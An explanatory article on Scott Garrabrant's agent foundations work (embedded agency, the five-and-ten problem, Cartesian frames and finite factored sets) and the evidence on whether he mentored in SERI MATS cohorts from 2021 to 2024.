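# Scott Garrabrant's agent foundations research and its links to SERI MATS

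## What the record shows about Garrabrant and SERI MATS

Scott Garrabrant is a mathematician who worked for many years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the danger from AI systems more capable than people. SERI MATS was the first name of a training programme, begun in 2021, that pairs newcomers to AI alignment with established researchers. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Garrabrant is not on any public mentor list found for the cohorts from 2021 to early 2024. The known links are through Magdalena Wache, who wrote a popular explanation of one of Garrabrant's theories at a SERI MATS workshop in 2022 and published a paper with Garrabrant in 2024.

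Garrabrant works in agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents, goals, beliefs and decisions are, meant to inform AI alignment. Researchers in the field mostly look for definitions and prove theorems about them, and seldom train or test AI models. One of their questions is how a reasoner can model a world that contains the reasoner. Garrabrant and Abram Demski, a colleague at MIRI, wrote about this question in their *Embedded Agency* essays. MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. From 2017 it put most of its effort into more engineering-heavy research, but kept a smaller group on agent foundations.

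MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the senior MIRI figures who had set up the team, had grown pessimistic that this kind of work could succeed in time as AI capabilities advanced. The leadership considered giving the team a new focus, or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding under MIRI's sponsorship, but decided against both. MIRI described the decision as parting ways and praised the team's work, while Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that the decision process had taken up much of Demski's research time in the first half of the year.

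MATS stands for ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars. The longer name, SERI MATS, comes from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which ran the programme in its first years. A mentor is an experienced researcher who supervises a few participants, usually for an hour or two a week. The programme called participants scholars in its early cohorts and now calls them fellows. A stream is the group of scholars who work on one mentor's research agenda, though several mentors can now lead a stream together.

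In the early years, scholars applied to a particular mentor rather than to the programme in general, and answered questions that the mentor had written, some of them very hard. An unannounced mentor would have had trouble recruiting anyone, so the announcements are close to a complete list of streams.

### The cohorts and their mentors

SERI MATS began in late 2021 with a six-week paid trial at ten hours a week. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, was the only mentor. Participants worked through his reading list, then each wrote a distillation, which explains existing research more clearly and extends it. Hubinger used these to decide who would go on to two months of original work. The organisers said they were interested in "alignment theory", by which they meant reasoning about the problem from first principles rather than running experiments. Garrabrant's research fits that description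 well, which may be one reason a Garrabrant stream is so easy to imagine.

*SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, the call for applications for the first full-scale cohort in summer 2022, lists six mentors: Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong. Scholars studied online from 6 June, spent two weeks of July on a trial project with a mentor, and worked in Berkeley from 25 July to 16 September.

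The winter cohort of 2022-23 was much larger. It started online on 7 November and met in Berkeley from 3 January to 24 February. *SERI MATS Program*, the call for that winter, named 17 mentors. Four of them, Barnes, Hubinger, Wentworth and Armstrong, had also been on the summer list. The other 13 were Nate Soares, Vanessa Kosoy, Andrew Critch, Richard Ngo, Alex Turner, Jesse Clifton, Dan Hendrycks, Neel Nanda, Victoria Krakovna, Owain Evans, Rebecca Gorman, Vivek Hebbar and Quintin Pope. Garrabrant is not on the list, though it was the most likely one to include him, since it has more theorists than any other from these years and one of them, Soares, was a senior figure at his institute.

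The summer 2023 announcement listed 15 names. Nine were also on the winter list: Turner, Hendrycks, Hubinger, Clifton, Wentworth, Nanda, Evans, Krakovna and Hebbar. The other six were Daniel Kokotajlo, Ethan Perez, Jeffrey Ladish, Lee Sharkey, Nicholas Kees Dupuis and a researcher who goes by Janus. Training began online on 5 June, and the research phase in Berkeley ran from 10 July to 1 September.

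The organisers had dropped SERI from the programme's name by October 2023, when applications opened for the winter 2023-24 cohort. They announced 13 individual mentors, including Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and David Dalrymple, as well as researchers from Sam Bowman's alignment group at New York University, naming four of them. Work in Berkeley began on 8 January 2024. Wentworth had mentored in the three previous cohorts but was not on the list. Most of those listed experimented with language models or studied their internals.

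### How complete the lists are

The mentor lists at first appear reliable. MATS counts 17 mentors and 58 scholars for winter 2022-23, and 15 mentors and 60 scholars for summer 2023. Both mentor totals match the number of names in the announcement.

However, the names behind the totals do not fully match. Claudia Shi mentored in summer 2023 without having been on the announced list, and Kokotajlo, who was on it, is missing from the final 15. Lee Sharkey returned that summer as a mentor from the previous winter, but was not among the 17 people announced for that winter. Either Sharkey replaced one of the 17 who dropped out, or the total of 17 is slightly off.

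All 15 mentors in the summer 2023 cohort are known by name, and Garrabrant was not one of them or a guest speaker in the cohort's seminars. For winter 2022-23, the only list is of announced mentors, and it left out at least one person who did mentor. Garrabrant could also have been left out, but nothing suggests this.

For summer 2022, the organisers announced six mentors, but MATS counts seven, for 31 scholars. MATS lists MIRI among the mentors' organisations, and the MATS home page describes Hubinger, in connection with that summer, as "then a Research Fellow at MIRI". Hubinger's affiliation already explains the MIRI listing, so the listing doesn't show that Garrabrant was the seventh mentor.

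The best candidate for the seventh mentor is William Saunders, then a research engineer at OpenAI. According to MATS's *Dane Sherburn*, a short alumni profile, Saunders mentored Sherburn in an "Autumn 2022 Cohort". That cohort was presumably the extension of the summer programme, since the organisers had offered to keep funding promising scholars after the two months in Berkeley, and MATS prints its description of the summer cohort below the profile. This is a guess from circumstantial evidence. If Saunders joined only in the autumn, the seventh mentor is still unidentified.

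Winter 2023-24 is the clearest example of how a mentor can be missing from an announcement. Vanessa Kosoy joined that cohort at the last moment, after the organisers had published their list, and had to advertise her stream separately. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* gives the number of scholars as 63, and a machine-written summary of it on Longterm Wiki gives the number of mentors as 20. The announcement lists 17 mentors, and Kosoy makes 18. If the figure of 20 is right, the announcement did not name two other mentors.

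The record also has a gap at the very beginning of the program. When the 2021 trial ended, the organisers invited researchers whom Hubinger knew to take on a participant for the next stage. It is unclear who accepted, if anyone did. Garrabrant and Hubinger worked at the same institute around then, so an informal arrangement in early 2022 would not have been strange, and it might not appear in any list.

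If Garrabrant had led a stream, it should have left other traces. Kosoy's late stream did, because Kosoy wrote about it and described what earlier scholars had gone on to do. Scholars usually thank their mentors in their papers and posts, and MATS names the mentor in many of its alumni profiles. No such acknowledgement of Garrabrant has turned up, nor has any statement by Garrabrant about mentoring there. The mentor page that MATS had online in 2026 is not evidence either way, since it covers current mentors. The lists leave room for an unannounced mentor in some cohorts, but without positive evidence that Garrabrant was one, the most reasonable reading is that Garrabrant did not lead a stream in these years.

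### Who mentored agent foundations work

SERI MATS supported agent foundations research through mentors other than Garrabrant. John Wentworth mentored most consistently, with scholars in summer 2022, winter 2022-23 and summer 2023. Wentworth is an independent researcher who studies how agents come to divide the world into high-level concepts. Vanessa Kosoy, who mentored in winter 2022-23 and again a year later, leads what Kosoy calls the learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents on top of the theory of machine learning. One of Kosoy's first scholars later took a long-term position working on that agenda.

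Nate Soares mentored SERI MATS scholars in winter 2022-23, the closest thing in the early record to a MIRI agent foundations stream. At least one of his scholars went on to MIRI, Garrabrant's institute. MATS's *Thomas Larsen* records that Larsen worked with Wentworth in summer 2022 and with Soares the following winter, then continued the same work at MIRI before leaving to found an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy. Eighteen months after that winter, Soares was one of the two people whose loss of confidence ended the agent foundations team.

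Agent foundations was always a minority interest in the programme. About a third of the projects in summer 2023 concerned evaluations and demonstrations of what AI models can do, and another fifth concerned interpretability, the study of how those models work internally. MATS mentions agent foundations among the remainder. Abram Demski and Richard Ngo have mentored work on it in later cohorts, and in 2026 MATS had a theory track for foundational research on agency and alignment.

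### Wache's explanation and the 2024 paper

The first documented link is *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures* (Wache, 2022), posted on 11 December 2022. It explains Garrabrant's theory of finite factored sets, a way of working out which variables come before others from the pattern of independence among them. Wache used coloured shapes and short exercises in place of the original's formal proofs. The post came out of a distillation workshop that Wentworth led at SERI MATS, so the exercise from the 2021 trial was evidently still in use. The moderators of the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI alignment, highlighted the post. On LessWrong's index page *Finite Factored Sets*, it has 183 points from readers' votes, compared with 151 for the post in which Garrabrant introduced the theory.

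Wache thanks Garrabrant, Leon Lang, Matt MacDermott, Jesse Hoogland and Marius Hobbhahn for feedback and discussion. The date falls in the online phase of the winter 2022-23 cohort, to which Hoogland and Hobbhahn certainly belonged. According to MATS, Hoogland was in Hubinger's stream, and MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn* lists Hobbhahn under Hubinger too. Wache was therefore very probably also a scholar that winter.

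It is less certain which stream Wache was in. Wentworth's is the natural guess, but leading a workshop is different from supervising someone's research, and at least two of the people who gave feedback were in someone else's stream. Garrabrant's comments on the draft show that he and Wache were in touch by the end of 2022. Researchers ordinarily comment on drafts about their own theories, though, and doing so does not make Garrabrant a mentor, formally or informally.

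The second link came two years later. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) recasts finite factored sets as an alternative to causal graphs, the diagrams of arrows that statisticians use to represent cause and effect. Its six authors are Garrabrant, Wache and Matthias Mayer, who marked themselves as equal contributors, and Sam Eisenstat, Leon Lang and Holger Dell. None of them listed MATS as an affiliation. Wache listed MIRI and Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), a separate research programme. Mayer listed MIRI and "Independent", Lang the University of Amsterdam, and Dell the Goethe University in Frankfurt and the IT University of Copenhagen.

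Garrabrant still listed MIRI as his affiliation when the paper appeared in December 2024, half a year after the agent foundations team was due to leave. The authors probably gave the institution where they had done the work. If so, Wache and Mayer both spent time at MIRI, or working with it, before the middle of 2024, though in what capacity is unknown.

Lang is the only other person who appears both in Wache's thanks and on the paper. This suggests that Lang was close to the winter 2022-23 cohort but does not establish that Lang was a scholar in it, since Wache thanks Garrabrant in the same sentence. Mayer has no known MATS cohort. The visible evidence of how Mayer came to work on the paper is Mayer's own LessWrong post, "A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets", which came out after Wache's.

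There is no record of how the six came to work together. Wache may well have gone from the workshop to the post, from the post to a conversation with Garrabrant, and from there to MIRI. If so, SERI MATS had a real part in the 2024 paper, because one of the paper's main authors learned the theory there, or at least first wrote about it there. But that sequence is inferred from dates and acknowledgements. Wache, Mayer and Lang were Garrabrant's co-authors, and there is no source for calling any of them Garrabrant's mentee.

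## Embedded agency and Cartesian frames

Most formal theories of rational choice put the agent outside the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), the paper version of their 2018 essays, illustrates this with Alexei, a character playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. The game is a function from button presses to pixels, and Alexei's mind is big enough to hold every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

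AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the standard formal model of someone in Alexei's position. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI itself is not computable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it.

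Emmy, the other character, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no fixed channels for input and output. She is smaller than her world, so she can't store a full model of it. She can reason about herself and change herself, and she consists of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Emmy is an embedded agent, and so is any real robot or person. Demski and Garrabrant divide the difficulties she faces into four problems, which they describe as heavily entangled:

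- Decision theory is the problem of choosing the best action when the choice is itself a fact about the world, so that the agent has no function into which it can feed different actions.
- Embedded world-models is the problem of forming good beliefs about a world too large for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe in full.
- Robust delegation is the problem of building, or turning into, a more intelligent successor that still serves the original agent's goals.
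- Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping the agent's own parts from pursuing goals that conflict with those of the whole.

Hutter has since examined the criticism of AIXI himself. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to state AIXI's commonly alleged failures precisely and prove that they occur. They focused on a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

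### The five-and-ten problem

The decision problem is the easiest of the four to illustrate. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money, so it should take the $10. A common way to compare the options is to calculate the expected payoff given each action. But if the agent knows it won't take an action, it assigns that action probability zero, and the formula for conditional probability then divides zero by zero.

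An agent that reasons by logical proof avoids the division but has a stranger problem. Suppose the agent is a program A, the world is a program U, and each has access to the other's source code. U returns 10 if A returns 10, and 5 if A returns 5. A spends a long time searching for proofs of the form "if A returns 5 then U returns x, and if A returns 10 then U returns y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

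This looks safe, but given enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5. Let P be the statement "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a proof of P exists. The agent finds it, compares 5 with 0, and returns 5.
2. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true as well, because A does not return 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
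3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this much just by following the two programs.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, covers exactly this situation: whenever a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P. So a proof of P does exist, and the agent takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent turns down the $10 because it expects to get nothing if it takes the $10, and it expects this only because it turns the $10 down. More reasoning won't correct the mistake, since the proof is valid.

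They admit that the example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the $10 only by default. An agent that looks for the shortest proofs first and takes the action those proofs support gets the $10 here. But replacing U with a program that behaves identically but is harder to predict makes the shortest proof spurious again.

Making the agent slightly uncertain about itself doesn't help much either. An agent that is 95% certain it faces this problem can still make the same error when reasoning about that 95% case. Another agent might always turn left because it believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It works better to make the agent occasionally try every action, at times it can't predict, so that it learns the actual consequences. But a random act can have different consequences from a habitual one. For example, a security guard might get away with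 a single unpredictable theft, but an employer who is a good judge of character would never hire a guard disposed to steal.

Demski and Garrabrant use the choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill to show that nobody can yet define "what would happen if I took the other bill" for an agent inside the world, even when every fact is known. They are not worried that future machines will take the $5, and people have no trouble taking the $10. The answer is obvious from the outside, but whoever poses the puzzle has already done "most of the work" by dividing the world into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole.

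### Agents and environments as a matrix

Garrabrant next developed a theory of such cuts. He published it in 2020 as a sequence of posts, *Cartesian Frames*. A paper of the same title (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presented part of it to philosophers.

Let W be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple (A, E, ·), where A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's options, and · is a function that maps each pair (a, e) to a world a · e in W. A small frame can be written as a matrix with a row for each agent option and a column for each environment option, like a game's payoff table with worlds in place of payoffs. Mathematicians already studied these objects as Chu spaces, so only the interpretation is new. The definition doesn't include time, inputs or outputs, because Garrabrant hoped to recover all three from the pattern of entries.

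In slides for a talk on *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) works through an example with an umbrella. The environment is rain or sun, and the agent knows the weather and has four options. Each world in the matrix is labeled by umbrella and weather, so "ur" means umbrella and rain, and "ns" means no umbrella and sun.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry | ur | us |
| Do not carry | nr | ns |
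| Carry only if it rains | ur | ns |
| Carry only if it is sunny | nr | us |

A property of the world is a set of worlds. For example, "the agent has an umbrella" is the set {ur, us}. With four worlds, there are 16 such sets.

The agent can ensure a property if at least one row lies entirely inside the corresponding set, because choosing that row guarantees the property whatever the weather. Here the agent can ensure the four rows, {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns} and {nr, us}, and every larger set that contains one of them.

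The agent can prevent a property if at least one row lies entirely outside the set. This is true of the same four pairs, each single world, and the empty set.

The agent controls a property if it can both ensure and prevent it. Only the four pairs meet this condition, so the agent controls whether it carries an umbrella and whether that choice matches the weather.

An agent observes a property S if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, it has an option that leads to the same world as a₀ whenever the resulting world is in S, and to the same world as a₁ whenever it is not. This means its choice can depend on S in any way. The agent in this example observes rain, {ur, nr}, and sun, {us, ns}. For instance, it can use the third row to combine "carry" in the rain with "do not carry" in the sun. Like every agent, it also observes the empty set and W. Its knowledge of the weather consists entirely in having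 the options in the last two rows. Without them, it would still control whether it carries an umbrella but would observe only the empty set and W.

### Why control excludes observation

No property in the example is both controlled and observed, and Garrabrant proves that this holds in every frame whose environment has at least one option. Suppose an agent both controls and observes S, and pick any environment option e. The agent can prevent S, so it has an option a₀ for which a₀ · e is outside S. It can also ensure S, so it has an option a₁ for which a₁ · e is inside S. Because it observes S, it has an option a that copies a₀ if the result is in S and copies a₁ if it is not. If a · e is in S, it equals a₀ · e, which is outside S. If a · e is outside S, it equals a₁ · e, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictions, so the agent can't both control and observe S.

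An agent cannot both observe and control S, because it could then adopt the policy of making S false exactly when S is true, which is the same contradiction as in the liar paradox. The result also suggests an order in time, since whatever an agent observes must already be settled when it acts.

This definition of observation gives odd results in extreme cases. An agent with only one option observes everything, because it has no choices that could fail to depend on the facts, while an agent that simply picks the world observes nothing of interest. Observation here is closer to what an agent's choices can respond to than to seeing.

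Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, found a similar result about degrees of influence. They measure an agent's empowerment, which is how much its actions influence what it later observes, and its plasticity, which is how much its observations influence its actions. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its own plasticity and empowerment can be in tension. Their result concerns the total amounts of each, whereas Garrabrant's theorem is absolute but concerns one property at a time, so it allows an agent to control many properties and observe many others.

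### Comparing frames and finding subagents

Any set of worlds has many frames, and a morphism relates two of them. A morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and f in F. It acts as an interface between C's agent and D's environment. The function g translates options for C's agent into options for D's agent, h translates options for D's environment into options for C's environment, and the equation ensures that both frames give the same world. If a morphism from C to D exists, D's agent is in a sense at least as strong as C's.

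Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a driver who can take a seaside road or a highway. They represent each possible world by a number for how much she likes that outcome. She rates the seaside road 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, and the highway 5 in all weather. She then discovers a country road, which she rates 6 in all weather. Matching each old road and each kind of weather with itself gives a morphism from the old frame to the new one. There is no morphism back, because no entry in the old frame is 6.

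The old driver is also a subagent of the new one. She faces the same weather with fewer options, as if the new driver had promised never to take the country road. Garrabrant calls this an additive subagent. This relation can represent one agent before and after a commitment.

A multiplicative subagent is more like a member of a team. The umbrella carrier could be two people, one who decides what to do if it rains and one who decides what to do if it is sunny. To the first person, the second person's decision is part of the environment, like the weather. The first person can ensure that the pair has an umbrella if it rains, but controls nothing outright, because that person's decision makes no difference on a sunny day.

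Under the general definition, which covers both kinds, C's agent is a subagent of D's if it affects the world only through the choices of D's agent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent arises by first restricting the larger agent's options and then splitting off a member of the resulting team. This improves on a game's payoff table, which can't express that one player is part of another. The definition also helps state part of the subsystem problem, such as how far a group can tolerate members with different goals. It doesn't answer such questions, because frames include options and outcomes but not goals.

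### Whether frames remove the boundary

The theorist chooses the worlds, the options and the function, and this choice affects which options are distinct and what the agent can observe. If a coarser description of the umbrella example includes only whether the agent ends up wet or dry, "carry" and "carry only if it rains" become the same option, since both always leave the agent dry. The agent also stops observing the weather, because no property in the coarser description corresponds to rain.

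The five-and-ten problem shows the drawback of this freedom. As a frame, it has two rows and one column, with $5 in one row and $10 in the other, so the right choice is obvious. But the matrix already includes the outcome of the action the agent will not take. An embedded agent would have to work out that outcome itself, and the theory doesn't explain how. By Demski and Garrabrant's own standard, most of the problem must be solved before a frame can be written down, and the frame then describes the boundary between agent and world without removing it.

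Garrabrant replies to this kind of worry most fully in *Boundaries vs Frames* (Garrabrant, 2022), a response to work by Andrew Critch. Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) defines the boundary of a living system as an approximate, directed Markov blanket, roughly a layer of variables through which the inside and the outside influence each other. Garrabrant contrasts identifying an agent by listing the objects inside it, such as its atoms, with identifying it by factoring the possible states of the world into states of the agent and states of the environment. Every division of objects gives a factoring of states, but some factorings match no division of objects. A gene, a meme or an algorithm has no atoms of its own, and Garrabrant expects such "informational organisms" to become more powerful relative to physical ones.

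On this view, the choice of frame is the main problem of decision theory. If the state of the world is a pair, one can hold the environment's half fixed and vary the agent's half, which provides the counterfactuals that the five-and-ten agent lacked. Garrabrant also allows for thick boundaries, where the inside and the outside share some features and are independent only when those features are fixed. He thinks it may be necessary to reason with several frames at once, even if no single factoring underlies them all. This is a good argument for factoring states rather than listing objects, but it does not explain how an agent should find a suitable factoring.

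Readers of the post raised a different objection. One wrote that Critch was trying to say when a system contains an agent, while Cartesian frames are a general vocabulary that does not settle this. The objection is correct, since the definition allows any matrix, and swapping the rows and columns turns the environment into the agent. Garrabrant doesn't seem to regard this as a defect. In the podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (AXRP, 2021), he said a later version of subagents was partly meant to avoid having to choose what counts as an agent.

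There may be no neutral choice of frame. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a thermostat is an agent depends on where one draws its boundary, which variables one uses to explain its actions, and what one counts as a goal or as adapting. Their argument is philosophical and includes no formal proof. It supports Garrabrant's decision to make the boundary relative, though they too leave open how to select a frame. They mention the option of preferring whichever frame best predicts or explains the system.

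A more practical weakness is that the definitions are all-or-nothing. Garrabrant's slides add a third column to the umbrella matrix, for a meteor that strikes before the agent is born. The agent then controls nothing, however unlikely the meteor is, because every row contains the meteor world, but it still counts as observing whether the meteor strikes. Garrabrant and colleagues list probability over environments as future work. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) extends frames to many agents and adds "manageability", the power to ensure a property with a given certainty if the other agents behave in particular ways.

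Garrabrant's own complaint, which he explained in the AXRP interview, was more fundamental. The theory treated the function from A × E to W as given, when he thought it should have been derived from something more basic. Writing A × E assumes that one can vary the agent and the environment independently. He wanted to know what in the structure of the world makes that possible, and this question led to finite factored sets.

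## Finite factored sets and the work that followed

Causal graphs were the obvious existing tool for Garrabrant's question. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the theory behind them. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Some patterns of correlation among three or more variables fit only graphs in which a particular arrow points one way, so researchers can sometimes infer what causes what without running an experiment. Garrabrant admires this result, but in his introductory talk on finite factored sets, posted on LessWrong, he said that Pearl is "kind of cheating" because someone has to supply the list of variables first.

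The choice of variables matters. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and then reasons from the wrong variables. One could try to avoid the choice by listing only the possible states of the world and treating every question about the state as a variable, but many of these variables would then be functions of one another, which Pearl's methods for inferring causes from observations handle badly.

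Agents raise the same difficulty. A chess player picks a move because of what she expects to follow, and what follows depends on her move. If the expectation and the outcome are the same variable, the graph has a loop, which Pearl's theory does not allow. In the AXRP interview, Garrabrant suggested treating the expectation as a coarser copy of the outcome, since a coarse description can come earlier than a detailed one. He also thought his deepest disagreement with Pearl was about whether variables are real. For Garrabrant, a variable is only the information it carries, so it makes no sense to ask which of two identical variables a third one depends on.

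### Partitions, factorizations and histories

A partition of a set divides it into non-overlapping parts that together cover it. It acts as a variable, or as a question with one part for each answer. For the set {0, 1, 2, 3}, "small or large?" gives the parts {0, 1} and {2, 3}, "even or odd?" gives {0, 2} and {1, 3}, and "inner or outer?" gives {1, 2} and {0, 3}.

A factorization of a set is a collection of partitions, called factors, such that choosing one part from each factor always picks out exactly one element. Each factor must have more than one part. For example, "small or large?" and "even or odd?" form a factorization of {0, 1, 2, 3}, because each pair of answers picks out one number. "Large and even" gives 2, and "small and odd" gives 1. The factors work like coordinates. A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorizations.

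The set {0, 1, 2, 3} has four factorizations. Any two of the three questions above form one, which gives three, and the fourth has a single factor that puts each number in its own part. A set with a prime number of elements has only the single-factor kind, while a set of six has 61 factorizations and a set of eight has 1,681. Garrabrant was surprised that the standard online encyclopedia of integer sequences did not list these counts, and he added them in April 2021.

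The history of a partition is the smallest set of factors whose values are enough to determine which part an element is in. It depends on the factorization:

| Question | History if the factors are small/large and even/odd | History if the factors are small/large and inner/outer |
|---|---|---|
| Small or large? | small/large | small/large |
| Even or odd? | even/odd | both factors |
| Inner or outer? | both factors | inner/outer |
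| Is it 0? | both factors | both factors |

Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories share no factor. Partition X is before partition Y if Y's history includes every factor in X's history, and strictly before Y if Y's history also has at least one other factor. In the middle column, "small or large?" is orthogonal to "even or odd?" and strictly before "inner or outer?". In the right-hand column, "small or large?" is strictly before "even or odd?" instead.

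Garrabrant's talk makes it more natural to call this relation time by using the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. If the factors are the starting states of the cells, the history of a later cell is the set of starting cells that can affect it. This set contains nine cells after one step and grows with each further step. Garrabrant compares these histories to past light cones in physics, where an earlier event's cone lies inside a later one's.

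### The fundamental theorem

Orthogonality also has a conditional form, for when we already know something about the element. Suppose the factors are two coin flips, and we learn that the coins match. The first coin now tells us the second, so its history should include both. Garrabrant gets this result by adding a requirement to the definition. The history of X given an event E is the smallest set of factors H that meets two conditions:

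- Within E, the values of the factors in H determine X.
- Taking the H values from one element of E and the remaining values from another always gives an element of E.

The first coin alone fails the second condition, because combining heads from one matching pair with tails from another gives a pair that doesn't match. X and Y are orthogonal given a partition Z if, for every part z of Z, their histories given z share no factor.

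A probability distribution factors over a factored set if the factors are independent, so that the probability of an element is the product of the probabilities of the parts it belongs to. The fundamental theorem is that X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if, for every probability distribution P that factors over the set, and for all parts x, y and z,

P(x ∩ z) · P(y ∩ z) = P(x ∩ y ∩ z) · P(z).

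This equation is the usual definition of conditional independence, without the division, so that it also covers cases where z has probability zero.

To prove the harder direction, Garrabrant replaces the probabilities of the parts with unknowns, which turns each side of the equation into a polynomial. If the equation holds for every distribution that factors, the two polynomials must be identical. He then breaks them into irreducible polynomials, much as one breaks a number into primes, and shows that they can match only if the two histories share no factor.

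Popular summaries can lose the word "every". Wache writes that two variables are orthogonal if and only if they are independent. A footnote admits that this is a simplification, but the fuller version there doesn't restore the missing word. Without it the claim is false. Flip two fair coins, and let a third variable record whether they match. The first coin is independent of the third variable, since a match has probability 1/2 either way. But the third variable depends on both coins, so the two histories overlap. The independence disappears if the second coin is slightly unfair. (*Factored space models*, the 2024 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues, uses the same example but makes the first coin unfair, which actually leaves this independence intact.)

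### Inferring order from two bits

Wache's main example is an experiment that produces two bits, with these probabilities:

- P(00) = 1%
- P(01) = 9%
- P(10) = 81%
- P(11) = 9%

Let X be the first bit and Y the second. They are dependent, since X is 0 with probability 10% overall but only 1/82 (about 1.2%) when Y is 0. In a causal graph with just these two variables, X could cause Y, Y could cause X, or something else could cause both.

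Let Z be X XOR Y, which is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. Z is 0 for the outcomes 00 and 11, so it has a 1% + 9% = 10% probability of being 0. X and Z are both 0 only for the outcome 00, which has probability 1%. This equals the 10% probability that X is 0 times the 10% probability that Z is 0. The same rule holds for the other three combinations of values, so X and Z are independent.

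This suggests a factored set with factors X and Z. The history of X is {X} and the history of Z is {Z}. Y equals X XOR Z, so its history is {X, Z}, and X is strictly before Y. For example, X could be a bit someone sends down a noisy line, Z whether the noise flips it, and Y the bit that arrives.

Other factored sets could lie behind the same data, including ones with hidden structure. Garrabrant therefore defines a model as a factored set together with a function from its elements to the observed outcomes, and accepts a conclusion about time only if it holds in every model that fits the data. In Wache's version, a model fits if variables are orthogonal in it exactly when they are independent in the data. The proof that X comes before Y in all such models is short:

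1. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in X's history is in Y's history or Z's.
2. X and Z are independent, so their histories share no factor. X's history must therefore lie entirely within Y's.
3. By the same argument, Z's history lies entirely within Y's. It is not empty, because Z varies.
4. Y's history therefore contains at least one factor that X's does not, and X is strictly before Y.

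Wache met a lot of skepticism about this result and checked it with causal graphs. If Z is added as a third node, X and Z are independent of each other but both dependent on Y. This standard pattern rules out Y as a cause of X. Hidden common causes are still possible, but Wache argues that because Z is a function of X and Y, all the remaining graphs reduce to the one in which X and Z cause Y. So Pearl's methods can reach the same answer, but they normally don't because nobody thinks to include Z among the variables.

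Garrabrant thinks this kind of inference could also identify good concepts. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green, and is called "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1. The philosopher Nelson Goodman used artificial concepts like this to ask why some concepts are better than others for generalizing. The argument above can show that colour is strictly before bleenness, in a sense of "before" that has little to do with clock time. This gives a formal sense in which colour is more basic.

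### Whether the independence could be a coincidence

X and Z might be independent only because of the particular numbers. Suppose Y comes first and is 0 with probability 82%. If Y is 0, X is 0 with probability 1/82, and if Y is 1, X is 0 with probability 1/2. This process produces the same four percentages, but it has a different factored set, with one factor for Y and one for what X would be for each value of Y. In that factored set, Y is strictly before X.

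Wache's definition excludes this process, which the data alone cannot do, because it requires a model's structure to force every independence in it. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because a single factor with one value for each outcome can reproduce any distribution, and in that model X and Y have the same history.

The best reply is that the coincidence is fragile. If Y were 0 with probability 80% instead of 82% and nothing else changed, X and Z would both be 0 about 0.98% of the time, while independence would require about 1.20%. But if X and Z are the basic variables, they stay independent whatever their probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues prove more generally that if an independence holds for all the factoring distributions in some small region, it holds for all of them everywhere, so it must come from the structure. Accidental independences therefore need exact values,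 which probabilities drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never have. Pearl's theory relies on a similar assumption, and Andrew Critch pointed out during Garrabrant's talk that inferring a causal graph also needs assumptions, though only ones with "zero-measure exceptions".

This answers the objection in principle but not in practice. A finite sample can show that two variables are nearly independent, but never that they are exactly independent, and near-coincidences are not so rare. Considering every partition makes this worse. Five binary variables have 32 joint states, and a set of 32 elements has roughly 10²⁶ partitions, so many pairs of partitions would look independent by chance.

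Some exact values are also not accidents. With two fair coins, each coin is independent of the other and of whether they match. Steps 1 and 2 of the proof would then put the first coin's history inside the second's, even though the two histories share no factor. This is possible only if the first coin never varies, so no model fits two fair coins. Garrabrant acknowledges that the theory has no reasonable way to treat four equally likely outcomes. He had hoped to apply the theory to logical induction, his earlier method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, but he calls this limitation a major obstacle because such distributions are probably common there.

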